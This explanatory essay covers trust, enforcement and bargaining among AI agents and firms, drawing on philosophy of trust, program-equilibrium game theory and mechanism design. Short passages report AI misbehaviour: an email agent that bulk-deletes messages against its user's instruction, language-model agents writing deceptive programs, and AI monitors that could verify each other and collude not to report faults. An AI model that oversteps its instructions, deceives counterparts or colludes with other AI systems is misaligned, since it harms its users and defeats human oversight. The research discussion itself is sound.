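*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) defines a commitment as an actor binding itself to a course of action so that backing out is impossible or would leave it worse off. The commitment is credible if others believe the actor will follow through. AI systems may be able to make promises that people can't. A person who has read a patient's file cannot decide to forget it, but an AI system could credibly commit to erasing what it was told, which is the sort of guarantee the clinic is looking for. AI agents could also act on more complicated conditions than people can manage, which might lessen the problem of incomplete contracts.

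The same ability makes threats more effective. Criminals who lock up a victim's data are more likely to be paid if they can prove they will restore it. Commitments can also go wrong because nobody can take them back. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. It was meant to deter an attack, but once triggered it would have left little chance to stop a mistake. Keeping a person in charge doesn't always help. In 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard, after operators who had a minute to override the system trusted it instead.

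An agent making a commitment has to predict how others will respond, and a wrong prediction does more harm if the agent cannot withdraw. This is a reason to want understanding before making a binding commitment, though Hammond and colleagues don't argue that agents must know each other's goals. They recommend limits on the commitments AI agents may make, and research into agents that can renegotiate fairly. They also want other ways to build trust, including norms, monitoring that protects privacy, and identifiers that let agents acquire reputations. Agents might also read or simulate one another's code before dealing with each other, although this has had little use outside theory.

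### Delegation between AI agents

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a mixture of checks and trust for AI agents that hire other agents. It sorts tasks partly by how easily someone can verify the result. An agent can have a stranger write a mathematical proof, because a computer can check it, but open-ended research calls for a highly trusted agent or expensive supervision. The paper defines trust as how strongly the hiring agent believes that another can do a task in line with its "explicit constraints and implicit intent". A contract can state the constraints, but by definition it leaves out the implicit intent.

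Tomašev and colleagues want to reduce how much work needs such trust. Under their rule of "contract-first decomposition", an agent keeps splitting a task until someone can precisely verify the result of each part. The clinic might split its job into removing identical rows, putting dates into one format, and listing entries that could belong to the same patient. The first two parts are easy to check, but someone still has to decide whether two entries on the list belong to the same person. The rule is also hard to reconcile with another of their examples, designing a compelling logo, for which they expect a person to give repeated feedback.

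Longer chains of delegation make it harder to know whom to rely on. Suppose agent A hires B, and B hires C. A may have no contract with C, so B checks C's work and sends A a signed report. A then depends on B's ability to check, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party should certify that ability. They also warn that each agent may pass on a request that breaks no rule but no longer matches what the first party meant. They want agents to notice when a request is ambiguous in this way and ask about it.

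*Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce* (Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that an automated purchase can be technically correct and still not be what the user expected. But one of its cases supports the enforcement side. Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence lab, told her email agent to confirm before acting. Her inbox was so large that the agent lost track of the instruction and started deleting messages in bulk. A gate that blocked every deletion until she approved it would have prevented this, regardless of how well the agent understood her.

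### The enforcement side's reply

Supporters of enforcement can fully accept the argument that it moves trust elsewhere. The designers of the Airlock nearly do so by listing the seven assumptions behind their guarantee. BreakerMag's *Bruce Schneier Is Right About Blockchain’s Biggest Flaw* agrees with Schneier that blockchains don't remove the need to trust human institutions, but calls this "hardly a fatal blow".

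Their reply, as with the reusable payment module, is that one open mechanism can be used with many unknown counterparts. To take invented figures, suppose the clinic pays either $200 to investigate each new firm, or $20,000 once to have experts examine a mechanism and then $10 per deal to use it. After *n* deals with different firms, the clinic has spent 200*n* dollars on investigations or 20,000 + 10*n* on the mechanism, so the mechanism is cheaper from the 106th deal. If 50 clinics split the cost of the examination evenly, it is cheaper from the third.

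Relying on one mechanism also concentrates the risk. If each of 1,000 firms has an independent 1% chance of cheating, the clinics can expect about 10 bad deals. If all the firms use one mechanism with a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, the average is the same, but the clinics will probably lose nothing and might lose everything at once. Relying on the mechanism is therefore a good choice if it is much more reliable than the typical firm, or if someone can limit the damage when it fails. Schneier's complaint that blockchain users have no recourse is strongest when such a mechanism fails.

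Openness could make a mechanism more reliable, because more people can look for faults. Kroehl (2026), in *Trust Without Trusting*, extends this idea to marketplaces that publish their admission rules. An auditor could check whether a marketplace follows its own rules, but participants would then have to trust the auditor. Kroehl, whose company runs an identity service for AI agents, proposes a test that anyone can recompute from public records. The test requires, among other conditions, a minimum number of independent participants and a cap on each one's share of votes. Kroehl admits that relying on such conditions "moves the difficulty rather than removing it", because someone has to measure whether they hold, but answers that everyone can repeat the measurement. Repeating it would expose a dishonest auditor, but false records or badly chosen rules could still produce a pass. For now, one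 organisation also runs the registry.

None of this helps the investor and the entrepreneur, who could share an excellent mechanism and still not know whether to use it. The supporters of enforcement and their critics therefore remain divided on nine points:

1. Supporters think it is enough to be able to rely on a counterpart's conduct, while critics think some dealings also require a belief in its goodwill.
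2. Even with perfect enforcement, two sides that hide how much they value an outcome may miss a deal that would benefit both, and it is unclear how far better mechanisms can prevent this.
3. Supporters hope that a contract can cover unforeseen events by stating what must always remain true, but critics expect the parties to need a continuing relationship to settle what they left out.
4. When a contract can enforce only some of its terms, enforcing them may protect the parties or may draw effort away from the others.
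5. A shared formal definition may settle what a term means, or two agents may still apply it differently to the same case.
6. The sides disagree about how much of an agreement to put into fixed rules and how much to leave to someone's later judgement.
7. Blockchains, and networks that check every request wherever it comes from, may reduce the number of people whom users must trust or only make those people harder to see.
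8. Supporters are readier than critics to accept compilers and chips as the place where a chain of checks can safely stop.
9. Some researchers hope to read an AI system's goals from its internal workings, which would make understanding itself a matter of technical inspection, and others doubt that such readings can be reliable.

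## Reliance on conduct and trust in goodwill

Whether the clinic needs to believe in the firm's goodwill or only rely on its conduct depends on how these two attitudes differ. The usual starting point for distinguishing them is the philosopher Annette Baier's essay *Trust and Antitrust* (1986).

In Baier's view, trust is reliance on another person's goodwill. People can also rely on someone's habits, or on their fear or greed, as a blackmailer does. Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his habits, which were so regular that they used him as a clock. Baier observes that if he had overslept one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have betrayed them. She defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", and this vulnerability makes betrayal possible. Other philosophers dispute that all trust needs goodwill, so "goodwill trust" is a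 clearer name for the kind Baier describes.

We can rely on a person's conduct and trust in their goodwill at the same time. In Baier's example, someone has poisoned food on shop shelves. Shoppers can rely on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him take precautions, and also trust him to want his customers unharmed.

People who trust someone also give them some discretion. A parent who sends a child to post a letter trusts the child to do something sensible if the mailbox is sealed, such as bringing the letter home. Baier argues that a contract can't provide this discretion because the parties write terms only for events they imagine. Nobody makes a plumber promise not to plant explosives in the drains, for example. She adds that the most important things we entrust to others need more than non-interference to thrive. Since a gate can only forbid things, it is much better suited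 to keeping the records private than to looking after them.

Baier's *Trust* (1991) gives an example that could almost describe a smart contract. A man tells his bank to send a friend the same flowers every year on her birthday. She can count on getting them unless the bank collapses, but if she said she trusted him to remember, she could only mean it ironically. The clinic may be satisfied with this kind of assurance about its $500.

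### Other accounts of trust

Baier's critics object that relying on someone's goodwill is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. People often trust strangers without supposing that the strangers wish them well, and a swindler relies on his victims' goodwill without trusting them. In *Trust and the Trickster Problem*, Cogley gives the example of the fraudster Bernie Madoff, who might tell a potential investor that he was counting on her to complete a deal. If she refused, it would be absurd for him to feel betrayed. Cogley concludes that trusting people means believing that they owe us their goodwill. Whoever sent the fake visa-office email in the travel example was counting on the agent's helpfulness much as Madoff counted on his investors'.

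Four other accounts of trust set different requirements for the trusted party. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* covers all four and the main objections to them.

Russell Hardin replaces goodwill with self-interest. In his "encapsulated interest" account, trustworthy people want a relationship to continue, so they make the other person's interests part of their own. The encyclopedia entry describes an employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well, but only because he likes to have them around to fantasise about. He protects the interests that keep them working for him and ignores their interest in not being objectified, which they don't know he is violating. He seems to be trustworthy on Hardin's account, though the women would disagree if they knew. A data firm could likewise protect its client's interests only where the client can see the results.

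In 1996, Karen Jones described trust as optimism that another person's goodwill and competence will extend to our dealings with them, plus an expectation that they will be directly moved by the thought that we are counting on them. Cogley thinks optimism is too weak and requires belief instead. In an example from the reference article *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, someone lends £100 to a relative who never repays debts and still hopes to be repaid, but it would be odd to call this trust. Jones later gave up the goodwill condition but kept the idea that trustworthy people treat our dependence on them as a reason to act.

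Richard Holton places the difference between reliance and trust in the attitude of the person who trusts. That person takes a "participant stance", which means treating the other as responsible for their actions, and is ready to feel betrayed. Katherine Hawley objects that this account covers too much. Her partner might rely on her to cook dinner every night and treat her as a responsible person without trusting her to cook, because she never took on the job.

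On Hawley's account, to trust people to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. A colleague who eats your leftovers because you often bring too much lunch to work merely relies on you, but may reasonably feel betrayed if the two of you plan tomorrow's lunch together and you then bring nothing. The commitment can be implicit or come with a job, and the motive for keeping it doesn't matter. Andrew Kirton offers a counterexample in which an enlisted man, struggling in the water after a shipwreck, trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, since the officers were relatively safe in lifeboats. He felt betrayed when the rescuers did their duty.

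### Whether checking someone rules out trusting them

Baier calls trust an alternative to vigilance and the threat of sanctions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but do not trust them if that reliance can only be disappointed and never betrayed. The entry also suggests that monitoring may reduce trust only past some threshold. A new verification tool therefore may not reduce the clinic's trust in its counterparts.

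The argument behind the claim is easiest to assess in its strictest form:

1. To trust the firm to do something, the clinic must accept that the firm could let it down in that respect.
2. A perfect gate makes it impossible for the firm to let the clinic down in that respect.
3. So the clinic cannot trust the firm to do what the gate already guarantees.

The conclusion applies only to the conduct the gate covers. Most of these philosophers treat trust as a relation between one person, another person, and something the first entrusts to the second. You may trust a neighbour to water your plants but not to look after your daughter. Likewise, the clinic can rely on attested software to keep the records from leaking and trust the firm's agent to report problems nobody listed.

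Baier allows that monitoring and trust can coexist. She describes an old-fashioned husband who suspects that his wife wants to bring up the children against his wishes. He may sensibly watch her more closely while still trusting her, and he has to trust her as long as he leaves her any discretion. If he decides that only fear of punishment restrains her, Baier expects him to cut her discretion to almost nothing. Parties who know nothing of each other's goals have the same reason to put as much as they can into the contract.

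People can take some precautions against a betrayal and still trust the other party not to commit it. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* distinguishes between making a betrayal less likely and making it less harmful. A parent who lends a teenager the car and then follows to watch is no longer trusting the teenager, whereas a parent who buys extra insurance still is. If the clinic replaced patients' names with codes before sending the records, a leak would do less damage, but the clinic would still depend on the firm not to leak them. Escrow is harder to classify because it limits what the clinic can lose and also gives the firm a reason to deliver.

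The firm's intentions still matter even if the gate is perfect. Hinchman argues in *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed* that people who do what we trusted them to do, but only because someone coerced them, betray our trust without disappointing it. Suppose the firm's agent tries to copy the records and the gate stops it. The clinic was relying on the gate, so by the strict argument it wasn't trusting the firm not to copy them. But it may have believed that the firm would never try, and it now has a reason to stop trusting the firm with anything the gate doesn't cover. Verification and trust therefore exclude each other at most for the same act at the same time, and a log of refused requests can help the clinic decide whom to trust where there is no gate.

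The absence of checks also does not show that trust is present. In Cogley's example, a woman whose husband has been unfaithful may stop monitoring him because she believes his promises or because monitoring him is too great a burden. She trusts him only in the first case. Similarly, a clinic that skips attestation to save money and hands over the records anyway is taking a risk without trust.

Whether people work less hard when someone checks on them is a separate, empirical question. Baier's warning that trust is "a fragile plant" that may not survive inspection of its roots concerns people who examine why they trust each other. She proposes that a trust relationship is morally sound if it would survive each side learning what the other relies on. A clinic would fail this test if it relied on the firm not realising how much criminals would pay for medical records. Reliance on a well-built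 gate survives the same exposure, since the gate works just as well when the firm knows about it.

### Williamson's case against the word

In *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization* (1993), the economist Oliver Williamson argued that talk of trust has little place in business. Commercial parties, he said, weigh the risk that the other side will cheat, add safeguards where these are worth their cost, and go ahead if the expected gain is high enough. He thought that calling this trust added nothing to the explanation and could mislead by suggesting that the parties had stopped calculating. He wanted to reserve the word for close personal relations, such as friendship and family, in which people deliberately don't calculate. One case he reinterpreted came from the sociologist James Coleman. A banker had agreed within minutes, over the telephone, to advance money to a shipowner, and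 Coleman offered this as an example of trust. Williamson argued that the banker knew the customer and judged the loan a good risk.

This fits much of the clinic's deal. Escrow, attestation and a good estimate of the remaining risk may be all that a $500 job needs, and the clinic's director would lose nothing by never using the word "trust". Part of the disagreement is also about wording. The philosopher Paul Faulkner separates predictive trust, which is reliance plus a belief that the other person will come through, from affective trust, which adds the expectation that they ought to. Williamson could accept everything Faulkner means by predictive trust and call it a calculated risk.

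Baier's plumber is a harder problem for Williamson, because a client can't estimate a risk that has never occurred to her. Williamson knew that real contracts have gaps, and he could answer that the clinic should estimate how the firm tends to behave when something unexpected happens. The clinic could look at an established firm's record, but there may be little to base an estimate on for an AI agent that has existed for a week, and the clinic would have to ask what the agent cares about to make any estimate.

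### A danger that the agreement did not mention

In the earlier example, the patient's list includes two drugs that are dangerous together. The gate would let the firm's agent attach a note to the file, but the contract doesn't require this. Writing a warning takes time, and the firm might be blamed if the warning were wrong.

| Account | The firm's agent warns the clinic if | Silence betrays the clinic if |
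|---|---|---|
| Baier | the firm wishes the clinic well | the clinic was relying on that goodwill |
| Jones, 1996 | the thought that the clinic is counting on the firm moves it, and drug safety falls within what the clinic counts on it for | the clinic expected that response |
| Holton | (no prediction, since the account describes the clinic's attitude) | the clinic held the firm responsible for such matters and was planning on its help |
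| Hawley | the firm has a commitment to report dangers and keeps it | that commitment exists, perhaps through the customs of the trade |
| Hardin | the firm wants more work from the clinic and so treats the clinic's interests as its own | the clinic could reasonably expect this |
| Williamson | the warning is worth more to the firm than it costs | never, because the clinic only misjudged a risk or left out a safeguard |

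The agent could also correct the prescription itself, but on Baier's account this would make it untrustworthy. Her example is a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple. However kind his intentions, he can't be trusted, because he has taken charge of more than the parents gave him. An agent with goodwill and an understanding of its job would leave the prescription alone and send the note.

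While the firm hopes for another job next month, most of the accounts lead to the same forecast. The forecasts differ if the firm is about to close and the clinic will never learn what its agent saw. On Hardin's and Williamson's accounts, the firm then has no reason to send the warning, but a firm with goodwill still does. The clinic could not tell from a long record of good service which kind of firm it has, since both kinds behave well as long as it is in their interest. So goodwill can matter even to a client who is interested only in conduct.

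The firm may need goodwill from the clinic as well. If its agent delays the job to check the danger with a pharmacist and delivers on Saturday, the escrow contract will already have refunded the fee. Shakespeare's Shylock broke no agreement, but Baier considers him untrustworthy because he insisted on the letter of one. She thinks people worth making promises to must know when not to hold others to them. The contract cannot judge when to make an exception, so the firm gets its $500 only if the clinic decides to pay anyway.

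### Whether an AI system can be trusted at all

So far, "the firm" has stood for both a company and the AI agent that acts for it. Mark Ryan, in *In AI We Trust* (2020), argues that nobody can properly trust an AI agent. Accounts of trust based on goodwill require feelings that AI systems lack, and accounts based on what people ought to do require someone who can bear responsibility. AI systems do satisfy accounts that treat trust as a prediction about performance, but Ryan thinks these accounts describe only reliance. He also worries that calling AI trustworthy shifts responsibility away from the people who build and use it.

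The accounts above have less uniform implications for AI systems. Jones wrote in 1996 that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted", although her examples of artificial agents were firms and government bodies. She requires that our dependence move the other party, and researchers could test a version of this requirement on an AI system. They could plant dangerous prescriptions in practice files, tell the agent in half the runs that the clinic has no other check, and see whether it reports more of them in those runs. If it did, that would show that the agent responds to dependence, but not that it feels anything. Hawley ignores motives, so her account seems easier for an AI system to satisfy, but the system would need commitments of its own. She doubted that even companies qualify. According to Bennett's *Trusting groups* (2023), her main reason was that the distinction between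 trust and reliance does not carry over from individuals to groups.

Philip Nickel's *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2022) offers a way to avoid the dispute. Doctors who use a diagnostic system give it discretion over medical questions, as Baier's parent gives discretion to a child with a letter. Nickel suggests that the system's developers exercise this discretion through it, so the doctors are trusting the developers. On this view, the clinic would be trusting the data firm, provided the firm shapes what its agent does in unexpected situations.

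If Ryan is right, the clinic loses a basis for complaint against the agent, but it still has to predict whether the agent will report the drugs. That depends on what the agent's training has led it to pursue, whether or not anyone calls the result goodwill. The clinic may also lose a way to influence the agent. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car in the hope that being trusted will make the teenager more responsible, which philosophers call therapeutic trust. This can work only on someone who responds to being trusted. If an agent does not, and no identifiable firm is accountable for it, the clinic can only predict and restrict its actions.

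## Private goals under perfect enforcement

Suppose a contract's terms are exact and cover every case that could arise, and a mechanism that never fails carries them out. The clinic still doesn't know what the firm wants, but this no longer puts its records or money at risk, because the firm can't break its promises, whatever its goals. Hidden goals still matter a good deal in the negotiation, though. The two sides must first agree on the promises, and the terms each will accept depend on what it wants.

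### Cooperation between programs that read each other

Game theorists study this kind of complete commitment with program games. Each player submits a computer program, which receives the text of the other player's program and then chooses an action for its player. The players cannot step in. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz coined the term "program equilibrium" for a set of programs in which no player would gain by replacing only its own.

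The clinic and the firm can play the Prisoner's Dilemma this way. With the usual payoffs, each gains 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gains 5 and the other gets 0. One of Tennenholtz's programs cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise cheats. If both players submit it, each gains 3. If only one does, the program cheats, so the other player gains at most 1. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, traces the idea to papers from 1984 and 1988.

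The program only compares two texts, so the counterpart's motives don't affect what it does. The method also works well beyond this game. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome the players can produce, provided each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimise its payoff (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*).

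The weakness is that the texts must match exactly. If the firm's programmer renames one variable, both programs will cheat, although they would otherwise behave identically. Two strangers who write their programs separately are unlikely to produce the same text.

### Cooperation by proof and by simulation

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. The paper's program looks for a mathematical proof that its counterpart will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and cheats if it doesn't.

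Two copies of this program will cooperate, even though each does so only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Let P be the statement "this program cooperates with its copy". If P has a proof, the program will find it and cooperate, so P is true. This reasoning can be formalized in the proof system, so the system can prove "if P is provable, then P". Löb's theorem says that a system that can prove this sentence can also prove P. Both programs therefore find a proof of P and cooperate. A cheat can't exploit the program, because the program cooperates only after proving that its counterpart will do the same.

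The original program could not run on a computer, because no procedure can always determine whether a proof exists. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that the argument still works if the program searches only for proofs up to a certain length. Cooper and colleagues add that such proofs may be infeasible for large neural networks, as formal verification currently is.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program that needs no proofs. With a small probability *e*, it cooperates outright. Otherwise, it runs the counterpart's program with itself as the opponent and copies the result. If both players submit it, the clinic's program may run the firm's, which may run the clinic's again, and so on. Each program has a chance *e* of cooperating outright, so the chain ends after 1/*e* programs on average, or ten if *e* is 0.1. The last program cooperates and each earlier one copies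 that result, so both players cooperate.

If the firm instead submits a program that always cheats, the clinic's program cooperates with probability *e*, giving the firm 5, and otherwise copies the cheating, giving the firm 1. The firm's average payoff is 5*e* + (1 − *e*) = 1 + 4*e*. Cooperating would give it 3, so always cheating gives the firm no advantage as long as *e* is at most 1/2.

Random cheating is harder to deter. Suppose that the firm's program cooperates with probability *q* and makes a new random choice each time it runs. The clinic's program copies the result of a trial run, which may differ from what the firm's program does when it counts. The firm's average is then

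1 + 4*e* + (3 − 5*e*)*q* − (1 − *e*)*q*².

With *e* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.8, this comes to about 3.02, slightly more than the firm would get by cooperating. Cooperating with certainty is the firm's best choice only if *e* is at most 1/3.

This limit depends on what the firm could gain by cheating. Oesterheld's 2022 note gives a lone cheat 4 instead of 5, which makes the limit 2/3. If a lone cheat got 7, no value of *e* would work, because a program that cooperated at random with probability 5/6 would average at least 3.08. So the clinic's programmer can ignore the firm's character but needs a rough idea of how much it would gain by cheating. A program that waits for a proof of cooperation doesn't have this problem.

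Clinics and firms don't all have to adopt the same program. Oesterheld proves that the simulating program and several proof-based ones cooperate with each other, while Tennenholtz's program cooperates with none of them. The simulating program is simple enough for the proof-based ones to prove that it will cooperate if they do.

Simulation becomes harder with three players, because each program has to run two others. If *e* is 0.1, each simulation starts 1.8 more on average, so the number of simulations can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines in advance how many layers of simulation there will be. Simulating programs can then sustain almost every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. They can't sustain some of those outcomes without the shared list.

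### Tests with language models and partial information

Most of these studies used programs that people wrote by hand. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can read and write such programs. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a counterpart that always cooperates, and checked the answers by running the strategies. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, or 84% after a tool replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. All the models did worse on strategies that involve chance. The test was fairly easy because the counterpart was as simple as possible. An agent in a real deal would have to predict how the other program would treat the agent's own program, which may be much more complicated.

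In another experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents running the language model Kimi-K2 play against each other for ten rounds. In each round, both agents read the program the other had written in the previous round, then wrote a program to play ten turns of a game. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone (the cooperative agents), and some to use deception where it helped. Each pairing was run ten times. All three types generally did best against the cooperative agents, but exploited them only moderately.

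Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the payoffs to model a population in which the more successful types become more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type. In the other game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take their opponent's, plain payoff maximisers always took over. Reading each other's code therefore didn't guarantee that the cooperative type would take over.

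The agents' instructions affected the programs they wrote. A separate model, GPT-4o, rarely if ever judged a program to be designed to mislead unless the agent that wrote it had been told to deceive. Enforcement can hold an agent to the program it has submitted, but its counterpart can't learn from that program what the agent will submit next time. The clinic therefore has more reason to care about the firm's goals if it expects further deals with the firm.

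Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied how much the programs need to see of each other in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. They used eight fixed programs, including a proof-based one, and payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. When every program could read the others in full, the 21 basic equilibria fell into three groups, in which each player gained 2, 1.5 and 0 respectively. In a simulated population where successful programs spread, every run ended in full cooperation. Two of the pairings depend on an unsolved problem in logic, and under the opposite assumption about it, about 96% of runs ended in full cooperation.

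Duclaux and colleagues then gave each program only a probability estimate of which program it was facing. They defined transparency as the share of uncertainty about the counterpart that this estimate removed. In one series, a program cooperated only if it was at least 80% sure of facing a program it would cooperate with. At a transparency of 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual cheating. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required more confidence needed more transparency, up to full transparency for those that required certainty. We can't infer from eight small programs in one game where such a threshold would lie for real AI systems.

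A more general theorem in the same paper covers cases where each player can replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but acts differently. The only stable outcomes are then those of the ordinary game, in which players can't read each other's programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players cheat. A record of the firm's past behaviour therefore isn't enough to sustain cooperation of this kind, since a program could pass every test and then cheat. Attestation of the exact software could be enough, if the clinic's agent can work out what that software will do.

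The method doesn't require knowing the counterpart's goals, so it would work just as well for the colluding agents that ARIA worries about. Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI systems whose job is to check one another. If two such systems can cooperate because each can verify the other's program, they can also agree not to report each other's faults.

### Choosing among equilibria

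In all of these examples, both players know the payoffs and can see that mutual cooperation is the obvious target. But most deals have many possible outcomes that would benefit both sides, and by Tennenholtz's theorem, programs could sustain any of them. If the clinic's program accepts only a price of $400 and the firm's accepts only $600, they will not trade, even though either price could be enforced. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, call the choice among equilibria "an unsolved and arguably unsolvable problem".

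Suppose two countries are disputing a newly navigable seaway. If both claim it by announcement, they share it and each gains 2. If one sends its navy and the other only announces a claim, the first gains 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, each loses 10. Each country may expect to be the one that gets 5, so they can't agree on a division.

The countries could instead write their moves on paper, after committing to turn each pair into a real outcome or a lottery over outcomes. A country that would have gained *v* in the real dispute would now expect 0.6*v* + 2. A gain of 5 stays the same, 2 becomes 3.2, 0 becomes 2, and −10 becomes −4. If both play on paper as they would have in reality, neither can expect to do worse. They don't have to agree on who should win, but whoever designs the scheme must know how much each country values each outcome.

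### Two reasons why deals fail

The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational states would ever fight, when war destroys something they could have divided between them. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) draws on two of his answers. A state may be unable to make a believable promise, or it may have private information, such as its military strength, that it has a reason to misrepresent. These are versions of the two obstacles that Dafoe and colleagues separate. Perfect enforcement makes promises believable, but a state can still have private information and a reason to misrepresent it.

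Suppose country A offers country B a share of territory worth 1, and B can accept or fight. War costs each side 0.1. B would win with probability 0.8 if its army is strong and 0.4 if it is weak, so a strong B expects 0.7 from fighting and a weak B expects 0.3. Only B knows whether its army is strong. If A offers 0.7, B will accept in either case, and A keeps 0.3. If A offers 0.3, a weak B will accept and A keeps 0.7, but a strong B will fight, leaving A with an average of 0.1. If A thinks the two cases are equally likely, the low offer gives it an average of 0.4, so it makes the low offer and risks a war.

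If B is strong, the war destroys 0.2 that the two could have shared. A guaranteed treaty wouldn't have helped, because A would still have offered the wrong terms. B could say that it is strong, but a weak B would say so too.

### The price of a private value

Two sides negotiating a price have the same difficulty. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can remove it under fairly ordinary conditions. Their theorem is about a buyer and a seller who may trade one item, and it assumes the following:

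- Each side privately knows its own value for the item, and the two values are statistically independent.
- Each value could lie anywhere in some range, both sides know how likely the different values are, and the two ranges overlap.
- Both sides care only about their average gain in money.
- Either side can walk away after learning its own value.
- Nobody else puts money into the deal.

Under these conditions, no procedure leads to a trade in every case where the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

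Suppose the clean file is worth between $0 and $1,000 to the clinic, and the job costs the firm between $0 and $1,000, with every figure equally likely. If the file is worth $600 to the clinic and the job costs the firm $450, a trade would create $150. A procedure might ask both sides for their figures and go ahead whenever the clinic's is higher. The clinic has no reason to understate its figure if the price it pays doesn't depend on what it reports, so it could pay the firm's reported cost of $450. For the same reason, the firm could receive the clinic's reported value of $600. Both would then report honestly, but someone would have to supply the missing $150. Over all possible cases, the shortfall averages $167 per meeting, exactly as much as the trades create. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result implies that no other way of arranging the payments would eliminate this shortfall.

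A procedure that pays for itself must therefore miss some worthwhile trades. In one simple procedure, each side submits a sealed price, and they trade at the midpoint if the clinic's offer is at least as high as the firm's demand. In the standard solution of this game, the clinic offers two-thirds of its value plus $83, and the firm demands two-thirds of its cost plus $250, so they trade only if the clinic's value exceeds the firm's cost by at least $250. If the clinic's value is $600 and the firm's cost is $450, the clinic offers $483 and the firm demands $550. They don't trade, though any price between $450 and $600 would have suited both.

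Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better on average in this case. If *d* is the amount, in thousands of dollars, by which the clinic's value exceeds the firm's cost, then the probability density of *d* is 1 − *d* for positive *d*. The average gain is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*), which is 1/6 if every worthwhile trade happens and 9/64 if only those with *d* of at least 1/4 do. The best procedure therefore yields about $141 per meeting out of a possible $167, or 84%. It misses 44% of worthwhile trades but loses only 16% of the value, because the trades it misses are the least valuable.

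These percentages depend on all figures being equally likely, and the loss disappears if the ranges don't overlap. If every clinic valued such a job at more than $600 and every firm could do it for less than $400, a fixed price of $500 would always work. Many routine purchases are probably like this, and in those cases knowing more about the other side's goals would not increase the gains from trade.

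### Signing early and trading in large markets

The theorem depends on either side being able to walk away once it knows its own value. Perfect enforcement can remove that option if the parties sign before either knows its value. Suppose the clinic and the firm do this, perhaps because nobody has yet looked at the records. Let *b* be the clinic's eventual value and *s* the firm's eventual cost, again in units of $1,000. Under their contract, both will report their figures, the firm will do the job if *b* is greater than *s*, and the clinic will pay 1/4 + (*b*² − *s*²)/2 whether or not the job goes ahead.

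Both sides then do best by being honest. If the clinic reports *r* when its true value is *b*, it gets the file with probability *r*, so the part of its expected gain that depends on *r* is *br* − *r*²/2, which is largest when *r* equals *b*. A similar calculation applies to the firm. Every worthwhile trade happens. Before learning its own figure, each side expects to gain $83. The economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet published the general form of this method in 1979.

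The contract needs strong enforcement because one side will often regret signing it. If the job is worth $600 to the clinic and costs the firm $450, the clinic pays $329, so the firm loses $121 and would leave if it could. Neither side needs to know the other's goals, but both must agree on how likely each possible value and cost is, because the payment formula depends on those probabilities. The method also doesn't help an AI agent whose principal already knows what the job is worth.

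Large markets don't require even this shared estimate. Suppose five clinics value a standard job at $900, $800, $700, $600 and $300, and it would cost five firms $200, $300, $400, $500 and $700. An organiser collects their figures and matches the highest value with the lowest cost, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. Four pairs could trade at a gain. The organiser drops the pair with the smallest gain, the $600 clinic and the $500 firm, and uses their figures as prices. The other three pairs trade, with each clinic paying $600 and each firm receiving $500.

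Nobody can get a better price by lying, because the prices come from a pair that doesn't trade. The market creates $1,500 of a possible $1,600 in gains, and the organiser keeps $300 of that. It loses only one trade however many people take part, so a market with 100 worthwhile trades would lose at most 1% of the gains. Preston McAfee, the economist who wrote the 1984 paper on programs that cooperate with their copies, published a more refined version of this rule in 1992.

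Here, ignorance of goals does almost no harm. But the rule works only if the jobs are interchangeable. A clinic with unusual records that only one or two firms can handle must again bargain with a single counterpart.

### Disclosure that depends on the other side

Each side could also prove its private information to the other. The strong country in the earlier example could invite inspectors to look at its army. If this has no drawbacks for strong countries, they will usually have a reason to do it, and a country that refuses will look weak. The option to disclose is often enough to avoid a war.

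DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a case in which this fails. Country B's army also has a weak point in one of two places. A wrong guess would hurt A more than a right one would help it, so A won't attack either place at random. But inspectors who assess B's strength would also find out where the weak point is, and A could then make a sneak attack. A strong B may therefore prefer to keep its secret and fight.

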